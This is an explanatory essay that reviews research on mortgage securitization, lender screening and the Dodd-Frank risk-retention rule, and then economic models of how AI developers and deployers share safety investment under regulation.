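These banks might have lent to visibly riskier people or in places where house prices fell further. To check this, Purnanandam matched 180 banks that made many loans for resale with similar-sized banks that made few. The paired banks lent mainly in the same state, to borrowers with similar incomes and loan-to-income ratios. Among these banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in lending for resale, roughly a typical difference between banks, was associated with a mortgage default rate 0.45 percentage points higher. That increase is about a third of the median rate. The records did not include credit scores, so Purnanandam also matched banks on the interest rates they charged, which should reflect any risk a lender had noticed. The difference remained, at 0.38 percentage points.

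Interest rates also gave Purnanandam indirect evidence about screening. A bank that investigates its borrowers should charge different rates to people who look alike on paper, because it learns different things about them. After he accounted for the visible features of borrowers, loans and banks, rates varied less at banks that made many loans for resale, with a standard deviation 17–28% smaller than at other banks.

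The link between resale and defaults was strongest at thinly capitalised banks, where the owners had less of their own money at stake. Among banks that made the same number of loans for resale, a one-standard-deviation fall in capital added about 0.18 points to the default rate. This pattern fits better with owners taking more risk because creditors would bear part of the loss than with banks selling loans only because they lacked the capital to hold them. Banks that only lacked capital could have used the sales to lend to good borrowers they would otherwise have turned away, so their loans should not have been worse.

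This is better evidence than the 620 cutoff because it compares lenders that relied on sales to very different degrees. But matching by state can miss large differences in house prices between towns. Buyers may also have taken the best loans before the market closed, and the banks' losses on the remaining loans would then exaggerate how badly they had screened all their loans. The study also covers only banks, not independent lenders such as New Century.

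Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, use the same collapse but measure the time lenders spent processing each application, which is closer to a measure of effort. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy loans only up to a legal size limit. At the end of 2007, loans above the limit became much harder to sell, while the market for smaller loans did not break down in the same way. Lenders then spent significantly more time on applications above the limit than on those below it. The gap grew most at large banks, thinly capitalised banks and banks that had relied more on selling loans.

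Processing time is an imperfect measure of screening, since an application can also wait in a queue or involve a complicated borrower. In the data Adelino and colleagues used, lenders also took longer over applicants whose applications looked riskier. But they found that loans processed more slowly defaulted less often, which suggests that processing time partly reflects useful checking. It is harder to rule out that lenders became more worried about large loans as house prices fell, and would have checked them more closely even if they could still sell them. Comparing larger and smaller loans in the same period accounts for general worry about housing, but not for worry specific to large loans.

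### Default forecasts that stopped working

If lenders collect less soft information, models based on older loans should also underpredict defaults. Suppose a lender in 1998 interviews ten applicants with the same credit score, learns that two are about to lose their jobs, and rejects them. A statistician who studies the eight accepted borrowers will find few defaults at that score. If the lender later stops asking about jobs and accepts all ten, the default rate at that score will be higher.

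*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) looked for this effect in securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. It fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to forecast defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and its errors grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers who had low credit scores or whose loans were large relative to the value of the house, for whom a lender most needs soft information. They were smaller for fully documented loans.

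They also found that interest rates came to depend more on information that investors could see. A borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half in 2006. Together with the narrower spread of rates that Purnanandam found, this suggests that lenders who sold loans increasingly priced them from a few numbers on a form.

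A change over time can have many causes, so Rajan and colleagues ran two checks. First, they fitted a model to part of the early period and used it to forecast defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was almost zero, so the method did not automatically predict too few defaults. Second, they added the change in each state's house prices during the two years after a loan was made, and kept refitting the model as newer loans arrived, but about half of the forecasting error remained. The model had also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001–2004, when house prices were still rising.

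The remaining half is not a measure of lost screening, because state averages hide local falls in prices and lenders were introducing new types of loan at the same time. Better computer systems may also have helped lenders to set rates from credit scores more accurately, which would strengthen the link between rates and scores even if lenders kept interviewing borrowers. The study's main value is in showing that errors were largest where soft information mattered most.

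The mortgage comparison also shows a weakness in relying on past safety records. A record describes outcomes under the checks people carried out at the time, so it may mislead buyers once sellers have less reason to carry them out. The same problem could affect a deployer that chooses an AI developer's new model because the developer's older models rarely failed.

### Sold and kept loans at one bank

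Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, studied all 721,767 home loans that a large American mortgage bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. Their data include almost everything the bank knew about each borrower. The bank sold 89% of the loans. Loans that had seemed more likely to sell when the bank made them later had more missed payments, which fits the theory that lenders screen less carefully when they expect to sell a loan. But the loans the bank actually sold did better than those it kept, the opposite of what one might expect if lenders sold their careless work to investors.

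Both findings can be true because several months often passed between lending and sale. By then, investors could see whether a borrower had already missed a payment, whether local house prices had fallen and how similar loans were doing. Private buyers usually asked for the files on a random 5–10% of the loans on offer, and some also asked to see the worst ones. Some contracts let buyers return loans that went bad within the first few months.

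An invented example shows how this reverses the comparison:

| | Loans made | Loans that go bad | Sold, with bad loans in brackets | Kept, with bad loans in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to sell, lightly screened | 100 | 20 | 90 (14) | 10 (6) |
| Hard to sell, carefully screened | 100 | 10 | 50 (3) | 50 (7) |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 140 (17) | 60 (13) |

The bank screened the easy-to-sell loans less carefully than the others, and twice as many went bad. But buyers avoided many of the bad loans in both groups, so only 12% of the sold loans went bad, compared with 22% of the kept loans. A researcher who compared only sold and kept loans would wrongly conclude that selling had done no harm.

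The finding about kept loans is fairly secure for this bank, but the finding about screening is less so. Jiang and colleagues used jumps at credit-score cutoffs, including 620, to isolate the effect of an easier sale. According to Bubb and Kaufman, the bank's share of loans sold rose by 2.7 points at 620 and its rate of missed payments by 5.6 points, so the objections to the original 620 study also apply here. Jiang and colleagues had nearly all the bank's information and could rule out many visible differences between borrowers, but they couldn't use it to determine why the bank chose to screen more lightly above 620.

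The bank was also unusual. It relied heavily on outside brokers and low-documentation loans, and its lending grew by 50% a year from 2004 to 2006. By early 2009, 28% of the loans in the sample had become delinquent. Even so, the case shows that a lender can neglect screening because it hopes to sell its loans, and still suffer much of the damage. An AI developer might similarly release a poorly tested model and be unable to sell it after early failures drive deployers away.

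### Shared optimism about house prices

Even a lender that keeps every loan may take little care if it expects house prices to rise, because a borrower in trouble can then sell the house and repay. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that this belief explains the crisis better than the view that informed insiders passed bad loans to ignorant investors. On their account, borrowers, lenders and investors were all mistakenly optimistic, and securitization helped them act on that optimism but did not create it.

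Part of the evidence from Foote and colleagues is that insiders lost heavily. Financial firms in the mortgage business had kept large exposures, and their losses, more than those of outside investors, nearly brought down the financial system in late 2008. Some of the biggest winners were hedge fund managers such as John Paulson and Michael Burry, who had little or no earlier experience with mortgages. Foote and colleagues also point out that issuers gave investors extensive information about the loans, and that Americans had traded mortgages for more than a century without much trouble.

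Foote and colleagues also reject the related claim that lenders tricked borrowers with low teaser rates. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% were paying more. The researchers also compared subprime loans with two-year teaser rates made in January of 2005, 2006 and 2007. The 2007 loans had the most missed payments, although their interest rate did not rise when the teaser period ended. This fits a crisis driven by house prices, since the 2007 borrowers had bought or refinanced near the peak.

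Financial firms' losses are strong evidence that they did not plan to pass all the risk to outsiders, but weaker evidence that lenders had good reasons to screen. A bank that holds securities backed by thousands of other lenders' loans will suffer if house prices fall, but those holdings give it little reason to phone a particular applicant's employer. A firm's losses also don't necessarily fall on the employees who earned bonuses by making or selling the loans. And some banks kept risk unintentionally, because they could not sell their loans when the market froze.

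Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tried to separate what people in the industry believed from what their employers rewarded. They used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by mid-level managers who had attended a large securitization conference in 2006. A manager who expected a crash might still sell mortgage securities for the bonus, but would have good reason not to buy a second home. The researchers compared these managers with financial analysts who covered companies outside homebuilding and with lawyers who did not specialise in property, two groups who should have known less about mortgages.

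The securitization managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom by buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses. They did not sell before the crash, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of both comparison groups. The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply, than around New York. Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases, but the analysts worked for similar financial firms and probably had good years too. People also buy homes to live in, but it would be odd for someone whose income depended on housing to buy a second house in 2005 while expecting a general collapse.

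This makes it unlikely that most such managers knew a crash was coming. They may still have doubted that the loans were sound, because a manager could know that many subprime borrowers had weak finances and expect rising house prices to cover the losses. Cheng and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the evidence on bad incentives, and that the two problems may have reinforced each other.

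Under the effort formula, with L = 100 and c = 200, a lender that keeps the whole loan chooses an effort of 0.5. If it wrongly believes that a default would cost only 20, because the house would sell for nearly the value of the loan, it chooses 0.1. A lender that makes the same mistake but keeps only 5% of the loan, with buyers who see none of its effort, chooses 0.005. Optimism reduces effort by four-fifths in both cases, so keeping more of the risk helps but does not correct the mistake. Foote and colleagues argue that optimistic firms would gladly keep a share of their loans, so a rule requiring it would not prevent another bubble. Similarly, an AI developer that sincerely underestimates how much harm its model can do would test too little even if it had to pay for all of that harm.

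Shared optimism about house prices cannot easily explain why results differed between lenders. Purnanandam found that banks that lent more for resale made worse loans, even compared with banks in the same state. This gap was smaller at banks with more capital. The most optimistic banks may have lent the most and had to sell loans to make room for new ones, but that would explain the smaller gap only if banks with more capital were also less optimistic. Mistaken beliefs about house prices probably explain much of the size of the crash, so the differences between banks are better evidence that expecting to sell a loan weakened screening.

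## What happened when loan sellers had to keep some of the risk

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Part of it was meant to discourage careless lending by making firms that securitize loans keep some of the risk. Regulators agreed on the detailed rules in October 2014. The rules took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other loans in December 2016, so economists could compare lending before and after.

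### The 5% rule

The rule, eCFR's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), requires the sponsor of a securitization, not the lender that checked the borrower, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The sponsor can hold a proportional slice, a first-loss slice worth 5% of the deal's market value, or the same amount of cash in a reserve account. It can also combine the two kinds of slice, for example 3% of one and 2% of the other. Furfine notes that the sponsor may not hedge this risk, for instance by buying a contract that pays out if the loans default.

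Buyers expect losses on first-loss securities and pay only about half their face value, so a first-loss slice worth 5% of a deal has a face value of about 10% of the deal. In a $1 billion pool, its holder would absorb roughly the first $100 million of losses, while the holder of a 5% proportional slice would bear $5 million of those losses.

The sponsor may sell part of its stake to a lender that supplied some of the loans, which returns a little of the risk to the firm that screened them. But the lender's share of the stake can't exceed its share of the pool. A lender that made 30% of the loans could take at most 30% of a 5% stake, or 1.5% of the pool. If the stake absorbs a proportional share of all losses, the lender would then bear 1.5 cents of each dollar lost on its own loans.

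### Home loans and other exemptions

Home loans got most of the blame for the crisis, but the rule has wide exemptions for them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can comply by guaranteeing their securities in full, as long as they remain under government control with federal financial support. Private sponsors don't have to keep any share of "qualifying" home loans. Furfine cites a study by Floros and White, who question why the definition of a qualifying loan leaves out the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, since both help predict default.

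Another part of Dodd-Frank requires home lenders to check that a borrower can repay, so it orders screening directly instead of giving lenders a financial reason to do it. Furfine cites research by DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, which found that this requirement raised interest rates on large home loans by 0.10–0.15 percentage points and eliminated about 15% of the affected lending.

Commercial property loans can also qualify for an exemption, but the standards are so strict that only about 4% of privately securitized loans in Furfine's data seemed to meet them. In 2018 a federal appeals court narrowed the rule by exempting managers who buy corporate loans on the open market and pool them. Orrick's *OCC proposes amendments to public welfare investment, credit risk retention, and nondiscrimination* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a bank regulator proposed deleting a special compliance option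 for these pools, which it said the ruling had made irrelevant. The rules for home loans may also change. CREFC's *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the federal housing finance regulator still has a risk-retention item on its agenda that seems to concern residential loans.

Because of these exemptions, the best evidence on the 5% rule comes from loans on offices, shops, hotels and apartment buildings.

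### Specialist buyers of the first-loss slice

In commercial property deals, the sponsor can sell the first-loss slice to one or two specialist investors, known as B-piece buyers, instead of keeping it. eCFR's *Commercial mortgage-backed securities* requires these buyers to pay in cash, without borrowing from other parties to the deal, and to review every loan in the pool. They must also hold the slice for at least five years without hedging it, and can then sell only to another buyer that accepts similar limits.

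*Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) describes a 2017 deal led by UBS and two other banks in which a fund run by the investment firm KKR bought the first-loss slice. In another deal that year, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley kept a proportional slice of a pool that included their own loans. First-loss slices accounted for 67.5% of the market in the first quarter of 2026, and proportional slices for 17.2%, according to CRE Daily's *CMBS Conduit Leaders Shift Risk-Retention Market*.

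A sponsor that sells the slice has no more of its own money at stake than before the rule. Selling to a B-piece buyer can still encourage screening, because these buyers know the business, agree on a price before the sponsor sells the safer securities, and can ask the sponsor to remove particular loans. In the effort formula, this raises v, the fraction of effort that buyers see and pay for, rather than s, the share of the loss that the seller keeps.

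Specialist buyers existed before the crisis too, but they could resell their slices immediately. Flynn and colleagues cite research by Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, who found that sponsors often sold first-loss slices into other securitizations, called collateralized debt obligations. The safer securities in the deals those slices came from later did worse, on average, than similar securities in other deals. Furfine adds that B-piece buyers rarely had loans removed in the last years before the crisis. The five-year holding period matters because an expert buyer is a weak check on the sponsor if it can quickly pass the risk to someone less informed.

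### Covered and exempt commercial loans

Furfine compared commercial property loans that sponsors securitized between January 2014 and March 2018. The rule covered 12,836 of them, and another 49,319 were effectively exempt because Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a similar body guaranteed the securities. If other changes in the economy affected both groups equally, any difference in how the groups changed was due to the rule.

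The table shows the averages. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan amount as a percentage of the property's value, and the coverage ratio is the property's income divided by the loan payments due. A safer loan has a lower loan-to-value ratio and a higher coverage ratio.

| | Covered loans, before and after the rule | Exempt loans, before and after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.66% and 4.75% | 3.96% and 3.90% |
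| Loan-to-value ratio | 65.2% and 61.2% | 68.5% and 68.7% |
| Coverage ratio | 1.81 and 2.01 | 1.65 and 1.55 |

Covered loans became safer and slightly more expensive, while exempt loans became riskier by at least one measure and slightly cheaper. Furfine then adjusted for differences such as the lender, the type of property, its location and market interest rates, and for lenders' uncertainty in late 2016 about whether a sponsor would securitize a new loan before the rule took effect. After these adjustments, he estimated that the rule raised interest rates by 0.47 percentage points, lowered loan-to-value ratios by 3.6 points and raised coverage ratios by 0.26.

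Sponsors clearly expected the rule to cost them something, since they securitized covered loans faster before the deadline. The median time to securitize these loans fell from 3.5 months in the first half of 2016 to just over two months in the six months before the deadline. Exempt loans showed no obvious change.

The exempt and covered loans may have had different prospects, because 87% of the exempt loans financed apartment buildings, while the covered loans also financed many hotels, offices and shops. When Furfine compared only apartment loans, he still found higher interest rates and lower loan-to-value ratios. In that group, loan-to-value ratios fell only for loans that a deal's sponsor had made itself. This fits the idea that retention mainly affects firms that both choose the loans and are responsible for the risk.

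Covered loans were also nearly 5 percentage points less likely to run into trouble after Furfine accounted for their interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and coverage ratios. This suggests lenders had improved their screening in ways those figures don't capture. But Furfine calls the result preliminary, and it looks too large, because only 4.6% of all the loans in the sample, including the older ones, were in any kind of trouble by June 2018. About 80% of those were still up to date with payments and had only gone on a watchlist.

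An improvement in average loan quality doesn't prove that lenders screened borrowers more carefully. Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025), in *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, review research linking the 5% rule to a fall in the volume of commercial mortgage securities. If sponsors stopped securitizing the weakest loans and other investors financed them instead, the securitized pools would improve without any change in screening.

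### Why estimates of the cost to borrowers differ

Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, also compared covered and exempt loans, using 63,153 loans that sponsors securitized between 2010 and 2019. Like Furfine, they found that the rule lowered loan-to-value ratios and raised coverage ratios. They found that it lowered interest rates, whereas Furfine found that it raised them.

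In principle, interest rates could rise or fall. Keeping risk is expensive for a sponsor, which may pass the cost on to borrowers. But lenders normally charge less for safer loans, such as those that are small relative to the property's value.

The periods the two studies cover may also matter. Sah and Singh's data start in 2010, soon after the crisis, when investors may still have demanded unusually high returns on private commercial mortgages. If so, rates on covered loans would have fallen over the decade even without the rule. Their data also extend to 2019, while Furfine's include only the first 15 months under the rule, when sponsors were still learning how to comply cheaply. The samples must differ in other ways too, since Sah and Singh's ten years of data contain about as many loans as Furfine's data from just over four years.

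Furfine's interest-rate estimate also depends on his method. It is 0.15 points without adjustments and rises to 0.27, 0.37 and finally 0.47 as he adds them. His estimate of the effect on loan-to-value ratios changes much less, from 4.2 points in the simple averages to 3.6 points in the final estimate. The two studies are therefore good evidence that lenders made covered loans more cautiously, but they leave open whether borrowers paid more for them.

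### The form of the stake as a signal

The rule made first-loss slices much larger. In 234 deals from 2004 to 2007, Furfine found that the average slice had a face value of 3.4% of the deal. In 24 deals that were subject to the rule and used only a first-loss slice, the average was 10.3%.

The slices also became almost identical in size. Before the crisis, most were between 1.5% and 5% of a deal, with larger slices for riskier pools. Under the rule, nearly all were between 10.0% and 10.6%. Flynn and colleagues found no sponsors that kept more than the required 5% of market value in 2017 and 2018. Investors could no longer learn anything from the amount a sponsor kept, much as Guo and Wu had warned.

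Sponsors could still choose which form of stake to keep. Among 206 deals, Flynn and colleagues found 98 in which the sponsor kept a first-loss slice, 89 with a proportional slice and 19 with a mixture of the two. Investors accepted yields 0.07–0.10 percentage points lower on securities from deals with only a first-loss slice. For bonds rated BBB, which suffer losses sooner than higher-rated ones, the gap was 0.6 to 1 percentage point.

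Flynn and colleagues explain this with a signalling model. A sponsor that knows its loans are good prefers the first-loss form because it loses less by taking the first losses than a sponsor with bad loans would. Sponsors usually sell the first-loss slice to a B-piece buyer, but the choice can still signal quality because an informed buyer will pay more for the slice if the loans are good. The yields also fit a simpler explanation, that investors value the buyer's review of every loan and its commitment to hold the slice for five years.

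Inside Mortgage Finance reported in May 2025 on contrary research, which suggests that sponsors can use an exemption in the rules to unload riskier slices and that investors may take this as a sign of weaker loans. If so, the form of risk retention a sponsor chooses is not a reliable guide to loan quality.

The retained stakes were large compared with past losses. Flynn and colleagues found that, among standard commercial mortgage deals from 2000 to 2016, losses by December 2017 were below 5% for every year of issue except 2008. They also estimated that loans from 2017 and 2018, if securitized in 2006–2008, would have lost at most 60% as much as the loans from those years. On these figures, losses would rarely use up a first-loss slice.

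### Stakes that sellers kept by choice

Studies of home loans made before the crisis can't use the 5% rule, so they compare deals in which sellers chose to keep different amounts of risk. Researchers usually couldn't see who held the riskiest securities. Demiroglu and James (2012, as described by Furfine and by Broxterman and colleagues) instead looked at whether the lender belonged to the same corporate group as the sponsor or the servicer, the company that collects payments. They assumed that a lender with such ties had more to lose from bad loans.

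Loans from these connected lenders defaulted less often and lost less money, especially when borrowers supplied little proof of income and soft information mattered most. Investors seem to have expected the difference, since they accepted lower yields on these deals. The deals also needed a smaller cushion of riskier securities to earn a top rating.

Begley and Purnanandam measured the thickness of the first-loss slice when a sponsor first sold the securities. Home loans in deals with a thicker slice had fewer missed payments. This is compatible with Furfine's finding that riskier commercial pools had larger slices, because investors demand more protection when they can see that a pool is risky. Among pools that look equally risky, a thick slice may still be a sign that the seller knows something good about the loans.

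These results agree with the theory, but they don't show what would happen if a law forced every seller to keep a stake. Sellers with good loans may have been more willing to keep risk, as in Leland and Pyle's model. Connected lenders may also have shared information with the sponsor more easily. And sponsors could sell the first-loss slice, so a thick slice doesn't prove that the seller still owned it.

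### Sponsors that control how bad loans are handled

The study by Broxterman and colleagues is the hardest test of retention, because the sponsors kept far more than 5%. It covers 198 securitizations, worth $143 billion in total, of short-term loans to property investors who planned to renovate buildings or find new tenants. The sponsors screened the borrowers and made the loans themselves. They also kept all the riskiest securities, mainly because of tax rules. These securities averaged about 18% of each deal and would take the first losses.

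Even so, these lenders took large risks between 2019 and 2022. They relied on increasingly optimistic forecasts of rents and property prices, and about a quarter of loans were for at least 80% of the building's current value. The share of loans with the strictest controls on the borrower's rental income fell from 58% in 2018 to 16% in 2022. By 2024, borrowers had fallen behind on 12.6% of loans in fixed pools, up from 0.6% in 2019, and on 8.4% in pools where the sponsor could replace loans, up from 1.2%. Higher interest rates and empty offices explain much of the increase, and nobody knows how the same lenders would have behaved with a smaller stake. But the case supports Foote and colleagues' argument that keeping risk does little to restrain a lender that shares the general optimism.

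Outside investors have so far suffered little from these problems, partly because sponsors often buy distressed loans out of the pool at full face value. Any loss then falls on the sponsor's own books, where investors in the pool can't see it. The sponsor would probably have borne most of that loss anyway because it holds the first-loss slice, so buying the loan mainly changes when and where the loss appears.

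Sponsors have a strong reason to do this. Each deal has a test that compares the value of its loans with the amount owed to outside investors, and a common minimum ratio is 1.20. If the ratio falls below the minimum, interest that would have gone to the sponsor goes to the outside investors, and the sponsor can no longer add loans to the pool. A modified loan lowers the ratio only after a new appraisal shows that the property has lost value, so a sponsor that can delay the appraisal can delay failing the test.

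Broxterman and colleagues illustrate the concern with a $1.66 billion pool sponsored by the lender Arbor. By June 2025, 42 of its 59 loans had new terms, but appraisals had reduced the pool's recorded value by only $18.5 million. They roughly estimate that the ratio was then about 1.21. They calculate that new appraisals of all 42 loans could reduce the value by more than $275 million, lowering the ratio to about 1.02. The pool would fail the test after a total reduction of only about $27 million. The sponsor therefore had a reason to delay appraisals, but these figures don't prove that it did so deliberately.

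The pattern across the market is similar. In about 44% of deals, the sponsor had ties to the special servicer, the company that decides what to do about distressed loans. In nearly half of those deals, it also had ties to the servicer that collects ordinary payments. Broxterman and colleagues followed 8,116 loans until each one was repaid in full, was bought out, had its terms changed or defaulted. In pools where the sponsor could replace loans and had ties to both servicers, loans defaulted at about a fifth of the rate in pools with independent servicers and had their terms changed at a rate about 40% higher. These sponsors also bought out loans more often when a pool had an unusually high share of distressed loans.

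Some of this may be good management. Sponsors know their borrowers, and giving a landlord more time can recover more money than seizing a half-renovated building. Loans in these pools were also more likely to end in full repayment. But while a sponsor postpones losses, it keeps collecting interest that the test might have sent to outside investors. If it later runs out of money to buy bad loans, those investors will bear the remaining losses and won't get that interest back. Sponsors borrow part of the money for both their stakes and these purchases, so they are most likely to run short in a severe downturn.

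Earlier research found similar conflicts in home loans. Broxterman and colleagues cite Huang and Nadauld, who studied pre-crisis deals in which the servicer had ties to the sponsor. Servicers in these deals delayed foreclosures and changed loan terms, so the riskiest securities, which the sponsor probably held, received interest for longer. The yields on the safest securities don't seem to have compensated investors for this.

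A B-piece buyer that holds the first-loss slice may have ties to the special servicer. The 5% rule partly addresses this problem by requiring an independent operating advisor to review the servicer's work, according to eCFR. Once the slice has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, the servicer must consult the advisor before major decisions. By then the buyer has little left to lose and may prefer to gamble on a recovery. The advisor can recommend replacing the servicer, but investors have to vote for it.

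Broxterman and colleagues want independent advisors or committees to have more power to block decisions when the sponsor has a conflict of interest. They also want clearer definitions of a default, a change of terms and the events that require a new appraisal. Without such limits, a seller with a large stake can protect that stake by controlling when losses count. An AI developer could do the same if it decided which of its models' failures to record as accidents.

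## Economic models of safety investment by AI developers and deployers

A mortgage lender does nearly all the screening itself, so models of loan sales only need to explain how carefully the lender screens borrowers. But both the developer and the deployer can make an AI product safer. For example, the developer can train its model not to give unqualified medical advice, and the deployer can add a filter or test the model on its own customers' questions. If one does more, the other may do less, so a rule aimed at one party can change what both do. Researchers have studied this using game theory models that contain no data on what AI firms spend, so the numbers below only illustrate incentives.

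### How a weak rule for deployers can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between one developer and one deployer. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to β₀, and the deployer raises it further to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the product earns r·β₁. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each pays for its own safety work, at a cost that rises with the square of the work:

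Developer's profit = δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The developer and deployer agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety or walks away.
4. The deployer adds its own safety work or walks away. If either party walks away, both earn nothing.

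Without a floor, the deployer keeps adding safety until a little more would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. It adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, however much the developer has already added. The developer invests δr/2c₀. As in the effort formula for lenders, each party's effort is proportional to its share of the gain.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the two parties split revenue equally. The developer invests 0.25, the deployer adds 0.25, and final safety is 0.5. Each party earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

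Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current level. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 with or without its help. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it still makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays in the market. The developer's revenue falls by only 0.005, and it saves its whole cost of 0.0625. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

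That is a small fall, but a weaker floor can lower safety more. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and final safety then equals the floor. A floor of 0.38 lowers safety by almost a quarter, although the developer gains only 0.0025 by stopping. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping.

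The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several floors, with the equal split held fixed.

| Floor | Developer invests | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
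| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Requiring a minimum safety level of 0.6 from the deployer alone raises safety, because that minimum is higher than the level the developer and deployer would have reached without a rule. The developer then does just enough work to keep the deployer from leaving the deal, and the deployer earns nothing.

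Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost and revenue formulas, some weak floor on the deployer will lower safety whenever both parties receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also let the parties choose the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor, to maximise their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, while the deployer's profit falls to zero. The developer no longer withdraws completely, as it did under the fixed split, but final safety is still 0.49, so the floor lowers safety in both cases.

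The result also appears when firms can invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three deployers in different fields, a safety floor on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total safety level across all three. The effect of a floor depends largely on whether work on safety makes work on performance cheaper or more expensive. If doing both is very expensive, the parties specialise. A floor on the developer then leads it to work on safety while the deployer works on performance, and a floor on the deployer reverses these roles.

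### Why both parties can gain from stricter rules

Safety is twice as high in the last row of the table as in the first, and both parties earn a third more. Without rules, each party pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both do less than would maximise their combined profit. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer bring them up to that level.

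Promises between the two to do this extra work wouldn't be credible on their own. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the deployer would do better by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest 0.5. Floors on both parties' investment make the promises credible. A floor on the developer alone raises safety to 0.75 and increases the deployer's profit, but reduces the developer's.

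Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some technology companies call for regulation. The argument holds only if customers notice safety and pay for it, because the higher profits come entirely from their payments. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the same floors would raise safety at the firms' expense.

### Fees that reward a safer AI model

Tsoy (2026) treats payment differently, in a model with one developer and several competing deployers. In one of his examples, several travel agencies use the same AI model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, and the developer bears none of this cost directly.

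The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over a fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. More training data makes accidents less common, but with diminishing returns. The developer's general data help each deployer less than data from that deployer's own field, but they help every deployer.

In this model, the deployer has a target level of safety and does whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. The developer's work therefore saves the deployer money, and the developer receives part of that saving through its fee.

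These invented numbers fit Tsoy's formulas. Each of 40 deployers wants the equivalent of 30 units of safety training in its own field, and every unit costs $1. If the developer does 100 units of general training, each deployer can do 10 fewer units of its own. If the developer does 400, each can do 20 fewer. Going from 100 units to 400 costs the developer $300 and saves the deployers $400 in total. But if bargaining gives the developer half of that saving, its fees rise by only $200, so it stops at 100 units.

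The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to continue, but each bargains separately, after the developer has done the work. The developer therefore invests too little, which wastes $100. The products remain just as safe because every deployer still reaches its target of 30. With more deployers, however, the developer may do so much training that the deployers stop adding any. Final safety then depends on the developer alone, and because it receives only part of the reward, the products can end up less safe than the firms would collectively want.

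The type of fee also affects how much a developer gains from safety work. A per-use fee raises the deployer's cost per sale and discourages use, while a flat subscription does not. If ten deployers sell fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means perfect substitutes), his formulas imply that a developer paid per use captures about a third less of the gain from its safety work.

Competition among deployers has two opposite effects on their investment. Each deployer invests more than would be best for the industry's profits, because a better product takes customers from its rivals. But strong competition also reduces each deployer's profits and sales, which weakens its reason to invest. Competition between developers mostly lowers fees in this model. It doesn't change how much safety work they do, because a better outside offer reduces what a deployer will pay by the same amount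 however much safety work the developer has done.

### Why the two models disagree about weak rules

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement affects deployers only if it exceeds the level they already aim for. If they aim for 30, a rule requiring 35 makes them do more, and the developer doesn't cut back. However, very strict rules may lead deployers to give up AI or make the developer leave the market.

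Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to the earlier model's simple costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The most important difference seems to be how a deployer responds when the developer does less. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety earns the same extra revenue, so without a rule the deployer adds 0.25 even if the developer has done nothing. A developer that cuts its work therefore makes the product less safe and loses revenue. A safety floor forces the deployer to make up the shortfall, so the developer can cut its work without losing much revenue. Tsoy's deployers have a safety target and make up the shortfall without a rule, so a floor below that target gives the developer no new opportunity to cut its work.

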